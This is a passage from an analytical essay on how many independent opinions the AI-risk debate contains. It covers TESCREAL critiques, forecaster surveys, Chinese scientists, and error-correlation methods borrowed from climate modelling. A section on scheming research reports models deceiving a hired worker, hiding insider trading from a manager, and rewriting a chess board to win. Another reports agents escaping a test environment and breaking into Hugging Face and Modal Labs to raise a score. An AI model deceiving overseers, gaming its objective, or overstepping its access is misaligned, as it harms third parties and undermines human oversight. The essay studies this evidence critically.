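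The reviewers also wrongly say that the investor Marc Andreessen helped to move the existential risk agenda to the centre of American policy. Andreessen thinks AI will be the best invention in history and that anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths it could have prevented, so his view is nearly the opposite of a worried researcher's. The reviewers may have confused him with such researchers because they draw on an argument that groups them together.

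### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres made that argument in a 2024 paper. TESCREAL stands for seven movements:

- transhumanism, which wants to use technology to enhance people radically
- extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement
- singularitarianism, which expects an intelligence explosion
- cosmism, which hopes to colonise space and re-engineer the universe
- rationalism
- effective altruism
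- longtermism

In the Truthdig conversation, Torres says the acronym began as a convenience, because whenever the two introduced someone like Bostrom, they had to list nearly all of these movements before making their point.

They start from transhumanism, which Torres calls the backbone of the bundle. Early twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children, and some of them developed the idea of going beyond humanity. Later transhumanists kept this aim but hoped to achieve it with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI. Gebru says she expected only a loose connection between eugenics and AGI. Then she read Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, and concluded that he wanted to build AGI in order to create beings that would succeed humans.

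DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* concludes that the racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people that drove the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres accepts that companies also want profit, but considers the ideology just as important.

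Gebru and Torres group people who fear AGI with people who want to build it faster. In their account, the two groups share a vision of digital minds spreading through space and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Their account therefore explains the race to build AGI at least as much as the worry about it.

Their paper also contains an argument that doesn't depend on history. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose, but can't properly test an undefined one like AGI for safety. Many researchers who worry about catastrophic risk would readily accept this.

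### Brennan's reply

Ozy Brennan replied in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism. Brennan finds the acronym useful for pointing out assumptions that people in Silicon Valley no longer notice. Republicans and Democrats disagree about almost everything, but a medieval peasant would notice that both believe in elections. In the same way, Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree completely about what to do but agree that AI will determine the future.

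Brennan's main objection is that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or colonise space. The cases of Hinton and Hofstadter support Brennan, since nothing suggests that either became alarmed because he was a transhumanist.

Brennan also says that worried people, unlike the person who spoke to Gebru, don't generally reason from minute probabilities. Most of them, Brennan says, expect very advanced AI within decades and think the danger is substantial. The median survey answers are consistent with this. Brennan argues that the disagreement is about facts and that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". That goes too far, because someone who thinks extinction has a 1% chance still has to decide how to weigh it against harm that people are certainly suffering now, which depends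 partly on how much future generations count.

### When does an origin count against a belief?

Suppose a man believes that his train leaves at 9:14 because he dreamed it did. Once he remembers the dream, he should stop relying on the belief, since he could have had the same dream whatever the timetable said. But the train may still leave at 9:14, and if the timetable confirms it, the dream no longer matters. Learning where a belief came from weakens the case for it only if the source has no connection with whether the belief is true, and only for someone who has no better reason to hold it.

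By this test, an origin in eugenics isn't enough to discredit an idea. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists. Researchers who measure racial bias in algorithms use the correlation coefficient that Pearson developed, and nobody thinks this makes their results false, because anyone can check the mathematics.

The TESCREAL argument is stronger against the belief that superhuman AI is coming soon. People who hope that technology will make them immortal want that belief to be true. If they would expect superhuman AI soon 90% of the time when it is near and 80% of the time when it isn't, their expectation has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Early transhumanist forecasts therefore deserve little weight, whether the forecasters were hopeful or afraid. Current AI systems now provide better evidence about AI's abilities.

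The hope for immortality does less to explain the belief that AI is dangerous, as Yudkowsky came to fear superhuman AI against his own wishes. Other motives could have pushed him toward this fear, because it is flattering to think you are one of the few people who can save the world. But the argument about goals and control has since reached many people who had no such motive, and they can judge whether it is sound without knowing who thought of it.

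Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument about what AGI is for. If a company's leaders despise some groups of people, that is a good reason to distrust what they will do with a powerful system, even if all their predictions come true.

### The critics' own origins

The critics do well on this test when they write about present harm. They measured how often face recognition fails and learned that it fails darker-skinned women. If the programs had worked equally well for everyone, the measurements would have shown that. Gebru and Mitchell also worked at Google, so their claims about how companies treat unwelcome research are based on experience.

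They do less well at judging how probable a catastrophe is. Nearly every prediction benefits someone, whether it is true or false, so knowing who gains doesn't show whether it is true. Bareis and colleagues offer a checklist for spotting dubious claims about AI. Its items include whether authors project exponential growth, calculate the chance of a disaster or use language that suggests a sudden break. An epidemiologist who warned in February 2020 that infections were about to double every few days would have looked suspicious on all three counts. A scholar who rejects warnings for such reasons, like a researcher who dismisses every grand promise about AI, provides little evidence about the danger.

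These scholars also have something at stake. Bareis and colleagues point out that attention is limited, so attention given to one possible future is taken from other problems. Gebru says that people who worry about superintelligence have come to dominate funding in her field and are "preventing me from doing my job". She may be right, but anyone who competes with another cause for money and attention has a motive to think its concerns are unfounded. Researchers who worry about catastrophe have the same motive when they call present harms minor.

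The critics' rhetoric also has ancestors that most of them would not welcome. Torres calls the bundle a new secular religion that promises heaven on earth. Edmund Burke attacked supporters of the French Revolution in a similar way in 1790, comparing the radical minister Richard Price to a fanatical preacher of the English Civil War. Torres isn't wrong just because Burke was a conservative, and the same applies to Yudkowsky and Galton's eugenics.

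Torres is the hardest of the critics to count. They spent years in the longtermist movement, and Bareis and colleagues quote a paper by Torres as an example of the belief that AGI could turn into superintelligence in a "momentary flash". Few critics know the worried researchers' arguments as well. But Torres turned mainly against the movement's ethics and politics, still expects technology to cause a catastrophe, and supports a moratorium on AI research. Their departure would be strong evidence against the danger if they had left because the researchers' arguments turned out to be unsound. Torres may be closer to Yudkowsky than to Thorstad on how dangerous AI is.

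## What evidence about AI risk comes from outside these groups?

Almost everyone with an informed opinion about AI risk in 2026 has had contact with at least some of the texts, teachers and funders that shaped worried researchers, unworried practitioners and critical scholars. Some people have had very little, though, and the behaviour of AI systems is evidence that doesn't begin as anyone's opinion. Most of this outside evidence concerns what AI can do and how reliably people can direct it, and very little concerns extinction.

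### Forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the 2022 persuasion tournament, started a standing panel in June 2025 that regularly makes forecasts about AI. To recruit its members, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues listed about 4,000 highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, AI company staff and policy researchers (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). About 280 of them took part, and referrals helped bring the number of experts to 339.

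About 28% of the people who accepted had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, while employees of leading AI laboratories made up 8% instead of 18%. The team defined ties broadly, counting anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. The results hardly changed when the team gave respondents with these ties less weight so that the panel resembled the invitation list.

This is reassuring about the first three surveys, which concentrated on AI progress, scientific discovery and adoption, but less so about a later survey whose subjects included catastrophe. Ties to effective altruism could greatly change someone's estimate of how many people AI will kill without changing their forecast of electricity use.

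The panelists also have a source in common, because FRI gives them all the same background figures. Before they forecast what share of American working hours would involve generative AI, they saw that it had recently been 2%. A later version of the study behind that figure gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. If the true share was near the middle of that range, everyone started from about half the true figure, and recruiting more experts wouldn't have corrected the error.

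The 60 superforecasters are more independent of the groups described so far. They mostly earned the title by forecasting geopolitics, which had nothing to do with their opinions about AI. FRI invited 67 and nearly all took part, so enthusiasts had little room to select themselves.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey from April and May 2026, in which superforecasters had raised their forecasts of AI's importance more than experts had. On a scale where electricity ranks 8 and the rise of humans 10, the superforecasters' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

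People with no career in AI now expect about as much from it as the experts do, which is good evidence about capability. But it isn't a warning, since about 70% of the superforecasters thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts and 42% of the public.

The next survey, in May and June, asked about catastrophe, which it defined as the death of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median probabilities that AI would cause one:

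| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In 2025 the experts on average gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress a 23% chance. If the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk this century comes to between 4% and 8%. This estimate is rough because it mixes averages and medians from surveys almost a year apart. It also looks closer to the AI Impacts medians than it is, because AI Impacts asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity needn't involve either.

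Superforecasters thought smaller disasters were more likely than the experts did. They gave a 70% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public. Concern about serious AI accidents therefore extends beyond people who have read Bostrom.

Superforecasters can be independent of Bostrom without being independent of one another or of the experts. In spring 2026 FRI asked people to predict the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model,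 so all three groups had probably guessed too low.

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 for the panel under its programme on risks from advanced AI, so the panel shares a funder with the AI Impacts survey. But Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, also co-wrote the panel's first paper. His involvement makes it less likely that the panel's questions rest on worried researchers' unexamined assumptions.

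The other large panel of 2026, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is less useful for this purpose because it used the Delphi method, in which participants see a summary of the group's answers before they answer again. This can correct careless mistakes, but it makes agreement in the last round weaker evidence than the same agreement in the first.

### Scientists in China

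Chinese scientists mostly have different employers and funders from the people in the Western debate, so their alarm would be important evidence if they had reached it on their own. Several of the most senior are alarmed. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many of their statements, but a memo of promising signals will leave out scientists who dismiss the worry, so it can't show how common alarm is.

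The most outspoken scientist in the memo is Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. That spring he had signed two Western appeals, the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. His later explanation, that a superintelligence would see us as we see ants, is also familiar from the Western debate. He may have reached his view before signing either appeal, but these statements are not evidence that he did.

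One of Andrew Yao's reasons for concern about AI comes from the theory of computation, the field in which he won the Turing Award. People in that field can often prove what an algorithm will do, and Yao says AGI has no such theoretical guarantees (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). He also warns that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, which is closer to the inherited argument. He taught at American universities for decades, and in 2023 he signed a joint statement about existential risk with scientists from other countries.

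Earlier statements are more useful because there was less to copy. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a 2015 article by Huang Tiejun, who later led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Huang argued that a machine could surpass the human brain and then improve itself. He was mostly hopeful, though he admitted that we might meet devils instead of angels, and he ended with a line from Turing translated into Classical Chinese. By 2021 he and six colleagues were writing about the risks of AGI, and their classification roughly matches one Western researchers had already published.

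Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, is the best example of someone whose worry about losing control of AI came from outside these groups. In 2022, before ChatGPT, he said that researchers had expected to lose control of robots only when robots became about as intelligent as people, but had already lost it while machines were still rudimentary. He meant that nobody can fully explain neural networks and that they fail unexpectedly, and he wanted to replace them with systems that combine learning with explicit knowledge. His main examples of harm were biased algorithms and deepfake fraud. He did not predict extinction, and at the time he dismissed the danger that people would use AI to make weapons. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, so he gains if people worry about it.

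| Scientist | Concern | Known contact with the West | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Bo | Even simple AI is hard to control | Two years in Illinois | High, but not about extinction |
| Andrew Yao | AGI lacks guarantees and may deceive people | American universities, joint statements | Partial |
| Huang Tiejun | Machines may surpass people, for good or ill | Quotes Turing, signed the call for a pause | Partial |
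| Zhang Ya-Qin | Safety matters more than technical progress | Microsoft | Cannot be placed |
| Zeng Yi | Superintelligence may cause extinction | Signed both Western appeals | Low |

Zhang Ya-Qin, who heads an AI research institute at Tsinghua University, is hard to grade because his best-known statement is so general. CGTN's *AI safety and responsibility above all else* (2023) reports his view that countries should put safety and responsibility above all technical and industrial advances, but doesn't mention which dangers he had in mind. He made the statement within three weeks of the news that Hinton had left Google.

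Few of these scientists say where they got their ideas, but AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* finds that prominent Western essays on the subject are freely accessible in China and that major technology and finance outlets there cover them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees China's AI safety institute, whose leaders include Yao and Zeng, as an example of "international-borne ideas" taking root in another political system. Chinese and Western scientists also write joint statements. According to ChinaTalk, Xue Lan, a leading adviser on technology policy, and Zhang Hongjiang, a founding chairman of Huang's academy, helped draft one with Western colleagues in Beijing in March 2024. Their signatures on it can't count as separate confirmation of their colleagues' views.

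Politics affects what these scientists say in public. Logogram warns that careful people in China avoid contradicting the party, and that some may talk about AI safety to appear far-sighted. But many of the statements it cites were in Chinese and for Chinese audiences, so they probably weren't meant to mislead foreigners. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures to prevent a loss of control. Scientists who say this after him need much less independence than those who said it in 2015 or 2022.

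Not everyone at the meetings is convinced. In an essay on a Tsinghua University website, Dong Ting describes scientists and officials nodding gravely as Hinton warned a Shanghai audience that AI could threaten our survival. She asks why, if the threat is existential, it hasn't united humanity. Her question is a good reason not to count everyone who nodded as convinced, though it doesn't show that Hinton is wrong, because governments may fail to cooperate even against a real danger.

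### The International AI Safety Report

The second International AI Safety Report appeared in February 2026 with the backing of over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. The advisers to the first edition, a year earlier, included Hinton, Russell, Narayanan, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin.

Contributors to the report who have already been counted shouldn't be counted again. The report also adds few new observations, because it mainly reviews existing research. Its range of contributors is still useful, because a summary of the evidence is less likely to be one-sided if Russell and Narayanan both had the chance to object to it. However, people who draft a text together tend to settle on wording they can all accept, and Bengio, as chair, presumably had the most influence on the report.

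### Experiments on AI models

Suppose a worried researcher hopes to find that a model disobeys an instruction to shut down. If she publishes her instructions and code, an unworried colleague can run the same test and count how often the model disobeys. If his count matches hers, what she hoped to find no longer matters. But her opinions may still have influenced which test she chose and how she described the result, since the same count can be described as "the model resisted shutdown" or "the model received two conflicting instructions."

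In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI "scheming" often goes wrong at this second step. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want the system to have. The critics, who work at the British government's AI Security Institute, compare this research with 1960s and 1970s attempts to teach apes human language.

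The ape research began with impressive stories. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", which looked like a new phrase but might have been two separate signs. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest sequence, of 16 signs, was a jumble of requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

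Summerfield and colleagues see similar conditions in research on scheming. They write that most of the papers come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a close community that expects AGI soon, so the field is at risk of groupthink. This is a claim about a shared source, and it could be checked against the papers' author lists. They also make four complaints about method, though they don't think all four apply to every paper:

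- Some claims rest on anecdotes. In one famous case, GPT-4 appeared to decide to hire a worker and deceive him, but a researcher had suggested the hiring website and used it on the model's behalf.
- Many studies have no proper control condition. Models that were told to give wrong answers gave more of them, which may only show that models follow instructions.
- It is often unclear what would count as scheming.
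- Researchers describe results in terms of beliefs and intentions that the results don't establish.

They also suggest testing the interpretation by giving a model conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend, and checking whether it disobeys as often as it does when the instructions concern shutting down. If it disobeyed 10% of the time in both cases, the shutdown result would be evidence of confusion about instructions, and hardly any evidence of a drive to survive. If it disobeyed 10% of the time about shutdown but 1% of the time about dessert, confusion alone would be a much worse explanation.

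One of the teams that Summerfield and colleagues criticise had already answered part of the criticism. Its model hid insider trading from its manager, and the team called this result an existence proof and declined to say how often such behaviour would occur. That is a fair defence, because one case is enough to show that a model can behave this way, but it doesn't show how common the behaviour is. Summerfield and colleagues also complain that none of the main papers appeared to have passed peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, one of the groups in question, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers far too long in a field that changes so quickly. This explains the lack of review but doesn't replace the scrutiny that review would have provided.

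The critics accepted at least one result after examining it. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues object that the study counted merely unexpected moves as hacks, but they accept that the claim about o3 seems warranted. Because they were looking for faults, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement from another member of the same circle. They also praise the field for publishing its data and code, and say they want better evidence because they take the risks seriously.

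AI companies can bias the evidence in the opposite direction by choosing which findings to publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Outsiders can't correct this bias by repeating published experiments, because they don't know about the unpublished ones.

### What AI agents did in July 2026

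On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source.

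The basic facts are hard to doubt because both the attacker's developer, OpenAI, and a victim, Hugging Face, reported them. OpenAI had the strongest motive to deny them, since the breach was embarrassing and, as Sam Altman said, forced the company to pause its own training. If OpenAI had invented the breach to advertise its agents' capabilities, Hugging Face would have had to report a break-in that never happened. Hugging Face also employs Margaret Mitchell, one of the best-known critical scholars, so it is hardly part of the worried lineage. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, have much closer ties to that lineage, but the basic facts don't depend on their work.

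The incident bears directly on whether AI agents will overstep their limits while pursuing a goal people gave them, and on whether developers can contain them. The companies were real and nobody had written a story to tempt the agents into misbehaving, so the incident avoids one of the objections to research on scheming. Another objection still applies, because we can't tell how often to expect such incidents without knowing how many similar tests ended harmlessly.

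The break-in is weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to get a better score, like the program in the boat race, which didn't require any wish for power or survival. People on both sides could also have expected something like it. Suppose such a break-in by 2026 was 90% likely if advanced AI is very hard to control, and 60% likely if it is an ordinary technology that sometimes fails badly. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.5, which would raise the probability that advanced AI is very hard to control from 10% to about 14%. Someone who had thought that agents would never break out of a test should change their mind much more.

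### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, all at companies building leading models. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The signatories saw AI development from the inside, so their concern could be valuable evidence.

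The AI workers' letter was fairly mild. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary. The letter concerns "automated AI development", in which AI does more of the work of building AI, according to CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Someone who mainly fears cyberattacks could sign it without hesitation. As with the extinction statement of 2023, signing didn't commit anyone to an estimate of the risk, and we don't know how many people declined.

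Signing also did not require employees of OpenAI or Anthropic to defy their employers, so they risked less by doing it. OpenAI issued a statement of support, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Anthropic's chief executive had signed. A slowdown that applied to every company would hurt each of them less than slowing down alone. Many of these employees do, however, own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable.

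Nobody seems to have asked the signatories how they became concerned. Some probably came through AI safety courses and fellowships, which send many of their graduates to these companies. Others may have changed their minds after watching AI do more and more of their work, or after the break-in at Hugging Face. An engineer in the second group would add new first-hand evidence about AI's capabilities, while someone who had believed the argument since university would be repeating a view they held before they joined the company.

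By early August, according to Willison (2026), signatures had risen to 1,324, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. Anyone who signed after the first day could see which famous colleagues had already signed. If the signatories' errors had a correlation of 0.2, the 190 later signatures would add about 0.003 to the effective number of independent opinions.

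## How many independent voices are left on each side?

Nobody appears to have measured how many independent opinions either side of the AI risk debate contains. Researchers have asked forum users whose timelines they rely on and mapped who writes papers with whom, but neither kind of study produces such a count. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) does, but for language models rather than people. Sixteen models responded to fifteen short cases that had no single right answer. Based on how similar their responses were, they counted as 1.69 voices on average, while one model asked repeatedly counted as 1.43. Similar answers can come from good judgement as well as from shared mistakes, so these figures don't measure shared error.

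### Twenty-four climate models

Climate scientists can do better because they can check their models against observations. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, examined 24 models that contributed to the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The report mostly averaged the models' projections, which works well only if their errors tend to cancel. Pennell and Reichler doubted they would, because some models shared code and some research centres had entered two versions of the same model.

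They compared each model's simulation of the climate from 1979 to 1999 with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall, cloud and air temperature. Subtracting the observations from the simulation gives a map of the model's errors. If two models have similar maps, they make the same mistakes in the same places. All the models shared errors to some extent. For rain and snow between December and February, even the least typical model's error map had a correlation of 0.52 with the average error map.

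Pennell and Reichler then removed from each map whatever it had in common with the average map, and correlated what was left for every pair of models. One of their two methods breaks this table of correlations down into separate patterns of error and measures the strength λ (lambda) of each:

effective number = (sum of all λ)² / (sum of all λ²)

The formula would give 24 if the models' errors were unrelated, because there would be 24 equally strong patterns, and 1 if the errors were identical, because a single pattern would account for everything. It actually gave about 7.5, and the other method gave about 9. Obvious duplicates explain little of this reduction. Leaving out six models that had a close relative from the same centre or with the same code raised the number by less than 10%.

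When Pennell and Reichler left the common error in, the first method counted the 24 models as only three to four. That figure is the better comparison for the AI risk debate, where the main worry is that everyone makes the same mistake. Even so, it is higher than the formula used earlier for people would give, because the climate method squares the correlations, which makes them smaller. If every pair of models had a correlation of 0.4, the climate method would give 5.1 and the earlier formula would give 2.4.

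Including related models can also change the projection itself. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) estimates the chance that the world will warm by more than 2 degrees under one emissions scenario. The estimate was 72% with 13 selected models and 85% with all 24, which included close relatives of the selected ones. A survey of AI researchers could be skewed in the same way, since a large lineage pulls the average towards its own view.

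### Galton's problem

Anthropologists had met this difficulty by 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage customs. *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889) compared about 350 peoples. More than thirty of them named parents after their children; a missionary in southern Africa, for example, was called "father of Mary". Among 22 of these peoples, husbands also lived with their wives' families, whereas Tylor would have expected about 11 by chance. He took such overlaps as evidence of causes at work throughout humanity.

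The statistician Francis Galton, who was in the audience, objected that these peoples might have borrowed their customs from one another or inherited them from a common ancestor. Bromham, Hua and colleagues (2018) explain his objection in *Parasites and politics* by describing customs from a common source as duplicates of one original. If twelve of Tylor's 22 peoples had inherited both customs from a single ancestral society, those twelve would count as only one case of the customs occurring together. A hundred researchers who took their view of AI from one book would likewise count as one independent opinion.

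Anthropologists tried to avoid counting related societies as independent cases by choosing ones that weren't neighbours. Their standard sample has 186 societies, but about half of its variables show signs of shared ancestry or location. Picking AI researchers from different universities and companies would probably still leave many shared sources for their opinions.

Estimating how closely the cases are related works better. Bromham and colleagues argue that even rough information about ancestry is better than none, because an analysis that ignores ancestry assumes that the Netherlands is no more likely to resemble Belgium than to resemble Zimbabwe. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, measured how closely nations' languages are related and how far apart the nations are. In simulated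 data with strong shared ancestry, 36% of ordinary analyses found a relationship that didn't exist, instead of the expected 5%. When they reanalysed twelve published findings and corrected for both measures, half were compatible with no relationship and half survived, and knowing only that nations share ancestors would not have been enough to predict which.

The intellectual ancestry of AI researchers is harder to trace than that of languages, since one person can learn from Bostrom, a supervisor and a failed experiment in the same year. But one method that Bromham and colleagues describe works without a complete family tree, by comparing pairs of societies that are more closely related to each other than to any other society in the study. Hinton and LeCun are roughly such a pair, with similar training and opposite views on catastrophic AI risk. Comparing a hundred such pairs could help show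 what besides training makes people worried, but it wouldn't show how many independent opinions there are.

### Substitutes for measuring errors

Pennell and Reichler knew the right answer for every point on their maps, but we don't know it for catastrophic AI risk, and waiting wouldn't solve the problem. If AI caused a catastrophe in 2060, every 5% estimate would have been too low, but a single event can't show whether people's errors are generally correlated. We would need the same people's answers to many questions.

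One substitute is to ask people whom they defer to. Suppose everyone's estimate is 30% a leader's opinion and 70% their own, and the errors in all these opinions are equally large and unrelated. The leader's share of the variance is then 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), so people's errors have a correlation of 0.16, and even a million people count as only about six independent opinions. If they give the leader half the weight, the correlation is 0.5 and they count as two. These weights can't be taken from the 2022 deference survey, because forum users only ranked their sources.

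Even with weights, a deference survey would overstate people's independence by missing influence they have forgotten or don't like to admit. It can also understate the independence of people who name a source whose reasoning they have checked carefully. The existing survey covered two forums close to the worried researchers, so we can't use it to tell whom LeCun's admirers rely on.

Citation data would cover both sides and go back decades. But a critic who cites Bostrom to attack him would look like a follower, and someone who picked up his argument in conversation wouldn't appear at all. Roytburg and Miller chose to study co-authorship partly because they consider citations a noisy sign of how people receive ideas. Citation counts would probably exaggerate the dependence of academics, who have to cite their predecessors, and understate that of engineers, who mostly don't write papers about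 risk.

Forecasts about AI that have already come true or failed are the only substitute that involves actual errors. In 2021, forecasters estimated that by June 2022 the best model would solve 12.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it rose to 67.5%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress on such tests between 2021 and 2023. On MATH, the results were at the far edge of what they had thought possible.

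Superforecasters and AI experts have very different backgrounds, so their shared errors are a reason to doubt that separate lineages make completely unrelated mistakes. But a few bad forecasts are limited evidence. MATH and MMLU scores probably rose for some of the same reasons, so the two misses are closer to one piece of evidence than two, which is Galton's problem again. The errors also concern what AI can do, not whether people can control it. And nobody seems to have sorted the forecasters by how worried they were, so we can't tell whether errors were more alike on one side than the other.

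Researchers could fill that last gap fairly easily. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a record of how accurate different kinds of forecaster are. If the organisers also asked participants about catastrophic risk and their main influences, they could compare how strongly forecasters' errors correlate within each side and between sides. The questions should cover accidents, regulation and adoption as well as test scores, so that one surprise about capability doesn't dominate the results.

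### What a second lineage adds

Until someone runs such a study, we can only try out a range of assumptions. The basic formula for the effective number treats everyone as equally related, but it extends easily to several lineages of equal size:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ + (n − m)σ)

Here n is the total number of people and m is the number in each lineage. Two people's errors have a correlation of ρ if they belong to the same lineage and σ if they belong to different ones. Each person's errors therefore have a correlation of ρ with those of m − 1 people and σ with those of the remaining n − m.

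All the correlations and numbers of lineages in this table are assumptions, not estimates.

| Number of lineages | ρ within a lineage | σ between lineages | 1,000 people count as | 10,000 people count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 | – | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One | 0.2 | – | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Two | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Two | 0.2 | 0 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Five | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Five | 0.2 | 0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |

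Multiplying the number of people by ten never adds more than half an independent opinion, while splitting the same 1,000 people into two unrelated lineages adds almost five. But lineages add much less if they share errors with one another. If σ is 0.1, the effective number of independent opinions can't rise above ten, however many lineages there are.

Like the single outsider considered earlier, a small lineage can matter if it gets enough weight. Suppose 990 people belong to one lineage and 10 to another, with ρ at 0.2 and no shared errors between the two. Weighting everyone equally gives an effective number of 5.1, while the best weighting gives 8.6. If the 990 put the risk of catastrophe at 10% on average and the 10 put it at 1%, the ordinary average is 9.9%. The best weighting gives the small lineage about 42% of the weight, which lowers the average to about 6%. If the small lineage were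 the more worried one, the same weighting would raise the average.

### The same assumptions for both sides

If 1,000 worried researchers face 10,000 unworried practitioners, a head count favours the practitioners by ten to one. But their effective numbers are almost the same under any row of the table, as long as the same row applies to both sides.

It would be hard to justify counting more independent voices on one side than on the other. The worried side includes people who followed Yudkowsky and Bostrom, people surprised by ChatGPT, and people who mainly fear that criminals or governments will misuse AI. The unworried side includes engineers who see fundamental limits in current methods, readers of *AI as Normal Technology*, and superforecasters with no stake in the field. A reader could reasonably count three lineages on each side, or two, or five.

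The number of independent voices also depends on the claim. Hinton and Bengio add independent opinions about AI's capabilities but hardly any about controlling it. Similarly, a practitioner who has found a limit in current methods adds evidence about when AGI will arrive, but very little about whether it would be safe.

Small differences in these judgements have large effects. Suppose each independent opinion from a worried person doubles the odds that AI will cause a catastrophe, and each one from an unworried person halves them. If each side is one lineage of 1,000 people with ρ at 0.2, their opinions cancel out. If we count the unworried as two unrelated lineages, the odds fall by a factor of about 30, and a reader who started at even odds should end up at 3%. If we split the worried side instead, the same reader should end up at 97%. Nobody has measured anything that would justify either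 choice, so a reader who uses this calculation to decide which side is right is relying on their own assumption about how many lineages there are.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study of worried participants and sceptics, there was reason to discount the opinions on both sides for shared influences, though discounting only one side can look justified. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the 11 worried participants came through referrals from Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and from the wider effective altruism community. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, who also tend to share methods, such as starting from how often similar things have happened before. If errors within each group had a correlation of 0.2, each group would count as about 3.7 independent people.

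The lack of surveys about what influenced practitioners doesn't justify discounting only the worried side, but an unequal discount could still turn out to be right. If a forecasting tournament found an error correlation of 0.4 among worried participants and 0.1 among unworried ones, 1,000 people would count as 2.5 independent opinions on the worried side and 9.9 on the other. Agreement among the unworried would then deserve about four times as much weight, at least on questions like those in the tournament, and the reverse would be true if the correlations were swapped.
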